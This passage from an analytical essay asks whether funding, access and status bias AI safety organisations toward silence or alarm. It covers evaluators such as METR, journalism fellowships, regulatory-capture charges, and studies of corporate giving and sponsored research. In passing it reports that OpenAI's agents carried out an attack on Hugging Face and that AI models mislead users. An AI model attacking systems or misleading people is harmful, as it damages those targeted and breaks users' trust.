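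An organisation's need for access is a better predictor of whether its staff signed than its need for money. The Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose executive director also signed, had both taken grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors' foundation holds Anthropic shares. METR takes no money from Coefficient Giving or Anthropic's staff, so it had little to lose financially, but nobody from METR or Apollo Research appears on the displayed list.

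Evaluators have a good reason other than fear not to sign such statements. METR had to judge Anthropic's next risk report, and readers would trust its judgement less if it had already declared the company unsafe. METR had also contributed more to the case against Anthropic than most of the signatories. Thirteen days before the statement appeared, it published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the Future of Life Institute used that assessment in its attack. Redwood's absence is also weak evidence of fear, because Buck Shlegeris had publicly called Amodei's view of AI takeover indefensible in April.

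None of the seven organisations both campaigns and depends on Anthropic for its work, so we cannot distinguish fear of losing access from an evaluator's ordinary neutrality.

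## The charge that money and status reward alarm

Critics outside the field accuse AI safety organisations more often of exaggerating than of keeping quiet. Money and status could reward alarm without anyone lying. Donors who want to prevent a catastrophe will give more to people who say it is likely and close. Journalists would rather quote a researcher who expects extinction than one who expects mixed results. Someone who studies the subject and decides the risk is small has no reason to found an organisation to reduce it. And if governments respond to alarm with rules that only a few rich companies can afford to follow, those companies have a reason to spread it.

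### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a version of this charge in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. The essay was about predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, rather than how dangerous it would be. She wrote that one AI organisation expected it within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build it sooner. A colleague of hers called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it.

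Taylor thought that people could raise money by predicting that advanced AI would arrive soon. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team would simulate a human brain within ten years, and his Human Brain Project later won €1.3 billion from the European Union. Fear of a rival can also bring in funding. In the 1980s a Japanese government project to build intelligent computers alarmed the United States, and some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had overstated the threat to get more government money. Taylor heard the same reasoning from people worried about AI risk, who said they had to build advanced AI first because others would build it carelessly. She believed that most of them were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying.

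One commenter replied that the same method could "prove" a bias towards distant predictions, or towards almost anything. Another pointed out that the respectable view among AI researchers in 2019 was that human-level AI was far away, and that many feared hype would damage the field's credibility and funding. Taylor agreed that people were also under pressure to sound mainstream.

She also wrote that she would have published a different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early arrival convincing. Those arguments look much better now. Six years later, a commenter who admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's economic impact wrote that the enthusiasts had been right in 2019, whatever their incentives. Taylor may have been right about the pressure to exaggerate, which is a good reason to check people's claims. But it doesn't show that the claims are false,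 and in this case it pushed people towards more accurate predictions.

### What companies could gain from warnings

Suspicion grew in 2026 when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI began to warn that their own products were dangerous. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes three theories about their motives. The first is that the warnings are hype, because they imply that a product capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second is that the warnings distract from the harm AI already does. The third is that the companies seek *regulatory capture*, in which they shape the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules hurt their competitors instead.

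Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, supports the distraction theory. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, she complains that people are again discussing existential risk while neglecting dangers such as military AI, which already helps to kill people. The report adds that Anthropic and OpenAI needed to raise money before listing on the stock market, which gave them a reason to appear powerful and cautious. But the warnings also followed the attack on Hugging Face, so the timing fits a sincere reaction equally well.

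David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known charge of regulatory capture in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports critics' fears that safety rules would push aside American companies that favour open-source models, which anyone can download and run. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, the columnist Tiana Lowe Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needed to keep its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue kept accelerating.

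Anthropic's record only partly fits this theory. It supported California's SB 53, whose costs fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors rather than on startups. The draft bill that leaked in October 2026 looks more self-serving. But a company that mainly wanted light regulation would be unwise to warn the public that AI might kill them.

The AI Now Institute makes a stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The institute argues that interest in existential risk tied governments more closely to the industry, since most of the resulting safety measures were voluntary and led by companies. For example, Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, helped the American and British safety institutes with testing standards. On this account, people who sincerely feared extinction could have helped the companies without meaning to.

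### The journalism fellowships

Nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hudson Crozier directed the charge at nonprofits. In the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warned about AI. The newspaper had already investigated one of them, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

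The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains journalists for three months and then places them in a newsroom for nine, according to its *Fellowship* page. It pays their salaries while they work for outlets such as *TIME*, Bloomberg and NBC News. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell was about to spend much more.

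Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants to the center from 11 funders since 2022.

| Funder | Amount | Share | Connection to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% | Its main donor was an early investor, and his charity now holds the shares |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% | He led an early investment round |
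| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% | None in these records |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% | Its leaders signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe |
| Seven small donors | $39,193 | under 1% | One runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models |

Anthropic is not on the list, though a database compiled from public sources could miss a private gift. About 97 per cent of the money came from two donors who had invested in the company, so "Anthropic allies" is fair if it means investors. But Open Philanthropy was paying for work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. Its main donor probably backed both Anthropic and Tarbell because he was worried about AI, which would explain the link without any plan to help the company.

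If the money were buying favourable coverage, Tarbell's fellows should go easier on Anthropic than other reporters do, and if it were buying alarm, their stories should be more frightening than those of colleagues on the same desk. The Washington Examiner made neither comparison. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. But the stories it lists are about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, data security, cheating and data centres' energy use, as well as AI models that mislead their users. Most of these stories could embarrass Anthropic as easily as its competitors, and several are about the present harms that extinction warnings supposedly distract from.

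Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that the fellows and their newsrooms had complete autonomy. That answers the charge that Tarbell edits their coverage, but Tarbell still chooses the fellows, and its money puts reporters who cover AI in understaffed newsrooms. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. A newsroom given a free reporter to cover AI will probably publish more about it, and some of that coverage will be worrying. The funders can therefore increase the amount of alarm in the news without editing any articles.

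Some of the conflicts of interest involve the AI safety field more than Anthropic. The NBC fellow covered OpenAI's legal pressure on its critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell, as NBC disclosed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell after its fellows interviewed him. He praised their accuracy and critical questions, and said he did not mean that they shared his opinions. Still, reporters should be wary of taking even small sums from people they write about.

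Other funders with an interest in AI also pay for journalism. OpenAI is giving another $10 million, half of it in product credits, to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The Pulitzer Center offers nine reporters up to $25,000 each to investigate what AI is doing to their communities. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), the Center accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and of capturing the media with grants. Newsrooms can therefore take money from people who fear extinction, from an AI company, or from people who regard talk of extinction as industry propaganda.

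### The attack on METR

Four days after Crozier's article, the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It argues that the whole field is a "reinforcing system" in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations produce and interpret alarming incidents, and donors pay journalists to cover them. It says the resulting fear leads to demands that evaluators get more power. The paper compares these evaluators to the experts who advised on policing social media, and names METR as Anthropic's favourite.

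Some of these links are real. OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood to study the Hugging Face attack, Coefficient Giving pays for journalism, and METR would gain work and influence if the law required outside evaluators. But OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and METR, which takes no money from AI companies, only investigated it afterwards.

The Foundation for Freedom Online also objects that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. Government funding seems unlikely to encourage alarm, because the president in 2026 called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax. The group also complains that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, but that has no bearing on the quality of METR's tests.

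METR has not consistently raised alarm or made Anthropic look good. It has twice judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low, which would be surprising if it profited from fear. But its November assessment brought the company unwelcome publicity two weeks before the listing, including ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which has taken Open Philanthropy's money, then attacked Anthropic on the eve of the listing. Both events would be surprising if Anthropic's allies controlled the field's message.

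A shared outlook explains more of the alarm than money does. Ajeya Cotra and several of her colleagues at METR had worked or trained elsewhere in AI safety before they joined. They would probably have worried about AI whoever paid them, but people with the same outlook can also make the same mistakes.

### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October 2026, Alexander calls the three theories about companies "clearly false". He first argues that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

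This is good evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger. Respondents had almost nothing to gain from exaggerating, since each answer was averaged with more than a thousand others, though people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. Alexander also says that company staff are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, but his figures don't compare the two groups.

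Academics have incentives too, as a commenter on Taylor's essay pointed out. Universities and think tanks sell advice, and a technology with great risks creates demand for it. Alexander counts Geoffrey Hinton among the prominent independents, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023. But Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon all left well-paid jobs before or while giving their warnings, which people interested only in money would be unlikely to do. Financial interest can also encourage reassurance. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

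Alexander's second argument is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that AI organisations would have to cooperate on safety as more of them joined in. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money and win.

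In 2013, Amodei could not have planned to promote a company he founded eight years later. But this doesn't explain how forcefully Anthropic repeats the warning today, or which laws it asks for. A sincere belief can also be useful to a business, whose marketing staff may emphasise it for that reason.

His argument also does not explain how sincere people rise to prominence. Amodei and Brockman both worked at OpenAI, and Alexander reports that Brockman usually won their disputes. At a nonprofit that depends on donors who fear extinction, the more worried candidate would have the advantage.

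### Who spread the attacks

Opponents of AI safety organisations have interests too. Model Republic published an analysis of more than 10,000 posts, which found that groups linked to the AI industry had amplified the attacks on the field. A count of posts can show who spread an accusation, but not whether anyone paid them to or whether the accusation is true. An industry group may repeat a story because it agrees with it, just as a Tarbell fellow may write about deepfakes because they are newsworthy.

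Some of the attacks also use misleading numbers. According to a *New York Post* article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the Bull Moose Project calculated that a network of "doomer" donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. That is about ten times what Manifund estimates the field's main funders gave in 2025. Coefficient also funds work on subjects such as animal welfare and immigration, so much of the total probably has nothing to do with AI. The Bull Moose Project's smaller figure, $611 million, combines donations to candidates and political groups with grants to safety organisations.

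The *Post* also quoted the head of Build American AI, who complained about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". His group is associated with Leading the Future, the network that opposed Alex Bores. Pigman's *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* describes an OpenAI-backed political organisation competing with one that received a major donation from Anthropic. Obsolete reports that OpenAI denies giving Leading the Future or Build American AI any money or support. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a political committee that supports AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). These donations are much more direct evidence of companies paying for political messages than the grants to Tarbell.

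### Different audiences, different rewards

The charges of timidity and exaggeration can both be true, because each audience rewards something different. Suppose researchers give honest estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and television producers invite them in proportion to those estimates. Someone who says 50 per cent is then ten times as likely to appear as someone who says 5 per cent. Suppose also that officials choose advisers in inverse proportion to their estimates.

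| Estimate of extinction | Share of researchers | Share of television guests | Share of officials' advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 19% | 78% |
| 15% | 40% | 44% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% | 37% | 2% |
| Average estimate | 13.5% | 26% | 8% |

Viewers would think the experts were about twice as worried as they are, while officials would think they were only slightly more than half as worried, even though no researcher in this example changed what they said. The preferences are invented, and real officials may favour advisers who give alarming warnings more than the example assumes, as ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers suggest.

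Fortune (2026) points out that when Hinton left Google in 2023, most people were still marvelling at ChatGPT and there was no public backlash for his warning to draw on. By the time Coxon resigned, voters were already angry about data centres. The same warning would have attracted far more attention in 2026, so the rewards of alarm can't explain why people gave it in 2023.

Not every popular warning is about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that safety groups have backed videos by online influencers and found allies among trade unions and conservatives, many of whom don't share the groups' most extreme fears. Their shared declaration of priorities called for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. A group that wants a large coalition therefore has a reason to make the public angrier at AI companies while saying less about extinction. Its campaign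 could be both exaggerated and timid, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertisements against the Great American AI Act arguably were.

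## Measured effects of funding and access in other fields

Most of the evidence about AI safety organisations comes from single cases, where nobody can see what a group would have said with a different funder or without its access to a company. Economists and medical researchers have studied similar relationships using thousands of observations and methods for estimating what would have happened otherwise. Their results suggest how large the effects might be and where to look for them.

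### Corporate donations to nonprofits

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite public comments and consider them. Both companies and nonprofits send comments, and officials may trust nonprofits more because they seem to have no financial interest. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from large companies' foundations. Their data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits.

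In one example from Bertrand and colleagues, Coca-Cola's foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after the gift it described the evidence as "unclear". The dentists might have changed their minds anyway, so the researchers compared each company-nonprofit pair with the same pair in other years.

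Researchers found that a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it a grant that year or the year before. In an average year, only 0.175 per cent of all possible pairs of a nonprofit and a company commented on the same rule. A recent grant was associated with an increase equal to 76 per cent of that average, or 46 per cent in the strictest version of the analysis. In that version, grants made the year after the comments had no association, which makes it less likely that the company and the nonprofit simply had a lasting interest in the same subjects.

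The effect on wording was much smaller. Bertrand and colleagues used software to measure how similar two comments were, and found that a recent grant brought the nonprofit's comment closer to the company's by 4.7 to 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation. If similarity follows a bell curve, an effect of 6.1 per cent would move a typical pair only from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The 6.1 per cent estimate comes from comparing each pair with itself and is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The tone of the grantees' comments didn't move measurably closer to that of their donors' comments.

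These small changes may still matter to policy. When a company and one of its recent grantees both commented on a proposed rule, the agency's explanation of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment, by about 16 per cent of a standard deviation.

The study's main weakness is that companies did not hand out grants at random. A company may have paid a nonprofit to change its position, or it may have noticed that the nonprofit already agreed with it about a coming rule and helped it speak up. Bertrand and colleagues think companies are unlikely to have timed their grants so precisely but can't rule it out. They point out that officials could be misled either way, because officials would hear more from nonprofits that agreed with a company without knowing that the company had paid them.

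Most corporate giving is probably not meant to influence anyone. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), four of the same economists estimated that 6.3 per cent of it may be politically motivated.

### Sponsored medical research

Drug companies pay for many of the studies that test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier comparisons of manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. This Cochrane review, a type of systematic survey that doctors rely on heavily, covered 75 papers. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), according to posts about the review collected by Altmetric.

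The usual checks for badly run studies did not explain the difference. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, suggests in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) that sponsors can influence a study through its research question and design. For example, a company could test its drug against a weak competitor. Researchers could then report every result honestly and still produce a misleading body of evidence.

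Some of the difference might have an innocent cause, since companies would prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed. This doesn't explain another of the review's findings, that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others. The ratio was 0.83, but it rests on only six papers, and the confidence interval, 0.70 to 0.98, almost includes 1, which would mean no difference. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that the review couldn't pool 19 papers on the size of treatment effects because they reported their data too differently.

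Anyone could apply the same test to AI evaluations by giving independent readers only the results and asking them to write the conclusions. If the evaluators' conclusions were regularly more reassuring than the readers', that would be better evidence of pressure than a comparison between evaluators who studied different models.

### What access is worth

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2011) estimated the monetary value of access to politicians. They studied former congressional staff who had become lobbyists in Washington between 1998 and 2008. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who once worked for that senator loses a contact but keeps all their knowledge and skill. Any sudden fall in the lobbyist's contract revenue is therefore probably due to the lost contact.

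Revenue fell by 24 per cent after the senator left, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. Revenue here means what clients paid for the contracts the lobbyist worked on, not the lobbyist's salary. It had not declined before the senator left, and it was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. The fall was larger if the senator had sat on a powerful committee, and was 36 per cent for the Finance Committee. The departure of a member of the House of Representatives had no significant effect on average.

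The Senate estimate comes from only 88 lobbyists. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues have no direct evidence that clients benefited from paying lobbyists, and they did not study what the lobbyists said. They show that access is valuable enough to give people a strong reason to protect it, but not that anyone keeps quiet for that reason.

Social media researchers are in a position closer to that of AI evaluators, because they depend on the platforms for data and only the platforms can run experiments on all their users. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their staff.

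Bak-Coleman and colleagues found such ties for 49 per cent of the articles, but readers could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20 per cent. Articles with ties were unusually common in research on why people share false information and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. We would expect this pattern if companies steered attention from their products to their users, but it may also arise because experiments on users need more help from a platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't prove that industry money redirected anyone's research. Their definition of a tie is also broad, since one co-author with a past collaboration is enough.

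They also compared public sources with the CVs of journal editors who were academics, and found that the public sources showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded one of these editors. Studies that rely on published grants to AI safety organisations could also miss a good deal of funding, particularly gifts from individuals.

### Research on AI itself

Researchers have tracked industry funding in AI more often than they have measured its effect on what people say. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year of their data. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared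 with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. This gap may exist because companies are good at picking promising work, or because their computing power makes the work better. Citation counts can't show whether funding changed a paper's conclusions.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to test whether companies gain influence by giving officials more technical evidence than anyone else can. In comments of the same length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. Tran and colleagues don't conclude that industry lacks influence, since companies can also lobby officials and testify to Congress. They did not record which policies each comment supported, so their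 results can't show whether a funder changed anyone's position.

Studies of regulatory capture mostly catalogue methods. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about what capture would look like in AI policy and how companies might achieve it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, used news articles about large AI events. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Researchers can use such lists to decide what to look for, but interviews and news reports tend to feature striking examples and can't show how common each method is.

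In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors argue that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people worried about human extinction, have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's online forums, careers advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another. A student might join a discussion group, choose a career on the community's advice, and later judge new research by its standards.

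This supports the view that selection and a shared outlook explain much of what the field says. A community like this could also agree sincerely for reasons that have little to do with any particular grant. But Ahmed and her co-authors describe one community in depth and do not compare it with others, so their work can't show whether AI safety is more closed than, say, climate science or AI ethics.

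### Which results carry over

Unlike the companies in the studies of donations and drug trials, Coefficient Giving has nothing to sell. The main financial interest anyone has identified behind its AI grants is the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz moved to his charity. The OpenAI Foundation is much more like the corporate foundations in *Hall of Mirrors*, because its wealth depends on a company that AI rules would affect. If its grantees start commenting on the same proposals as OpenAI, researchers will be able to use that paper's method almost unchanged.

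*Hall of Mirrors* found that funding had a much clearer effect on which rules nonprofits commented on than on what they wrote. This probably applies to AI safety too, since a grant pays for staff time that has to be spent on something. Critics may therefore learn more by asking which subjects a group stopped covering after a grant, or never took up, than by searching for softened sentences.

Unlike the nonprofits in *Hall of Mirrors*, AI evaluators usually tell readers about their ties. METR, for example, discloses its free tokens and describes the companies' power over its text. Evaluators also publish under their own names and need a reputation for accuracy to get more work. These protections are real but incomplete, because clinical researchers also publish under their own names and the Cochrane review still found a difference.

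None of these studies tested whether funding can lead recipients to warn of greater danger. The corporate donors usually had reason to want weaker rules, while a philanthropist who fears extinction might reward calls for stricter ones. Researchers should therefore check whether funding makes public statements more alarmed as well as less.

### A study of AI safety groups

Researchers could adapt the method of *Hall of Mirrors* using the grant dates in Open Philanthropy's public database. They could analyse comments to federal agencies, including those Tran and colleagues collected, along with testimony, newsletters and blog posts. Readers who did not know who had written each statement, or when, would record whether it mentioned extinction, asked for AI development to stop, or criticised a company by name. The researchers would then compare how each group's statements changed after a grant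 with how statements changed at similar groups that received no grant at that time.

The main explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Before the grant | During the grant | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder chose a group that already agreed | Close to the funder's views | No change | No change |
| The group censors itself | Blunt | Milder | Blunt again |
| The group sincerely changed its mind | Further from the funder's views | Closer | Stays closer |
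| The funder rewards alarm | Milder | More alarming | Milder again |

Criticism of Anthropic would be a sharper test. If Moskovitz's stake in the company matters, a grant should reduce criticism of Anthropic more than criticism of OpenAI, at least after Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. The two companies have behaved differently, but researchers could account for this by comparing grantees with groups that received no grants, since both saw the same behaviour.

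The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 was somewhat like a senator's departure. Ahmed and her co-authors describe how its Future Fund put large sums into the community before FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Its grantees lost a donor through no fault of their own, and many presumably came to depend more on Open Philanthropy. If that dependence shapes public statements, the grantees' statements should have moved towards Open Philanthropy's views more than those of groups that never had FTX money. The scandal complicates this comparison because it may also have made the grantees more careful about their reputations.

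The field's small size is a bigger problem. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 4,200 statements from groups with grants and as many from groups without. They would need more in practice, because statements from the same organisation resemble one another. With 200 of each, they could reliably detect only an effect between four and five times as large. A study that found nothing would therefore rule out a large effect, but not one as small as Bertrand and colleagues found.

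Timing could also mislead researchers, because a group that wants a grant may soften its language while it is applying, months before any money arrives. In the data, this would look like a funder choosing a group that already agreed with it. Application dates would help distinguish the two cases. Records of rejected applicants would also help, because those groups had the same reason to please the funder but never got the money. Coefficient Giving could give researchers confidential access to both, and let them compare the groups it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.
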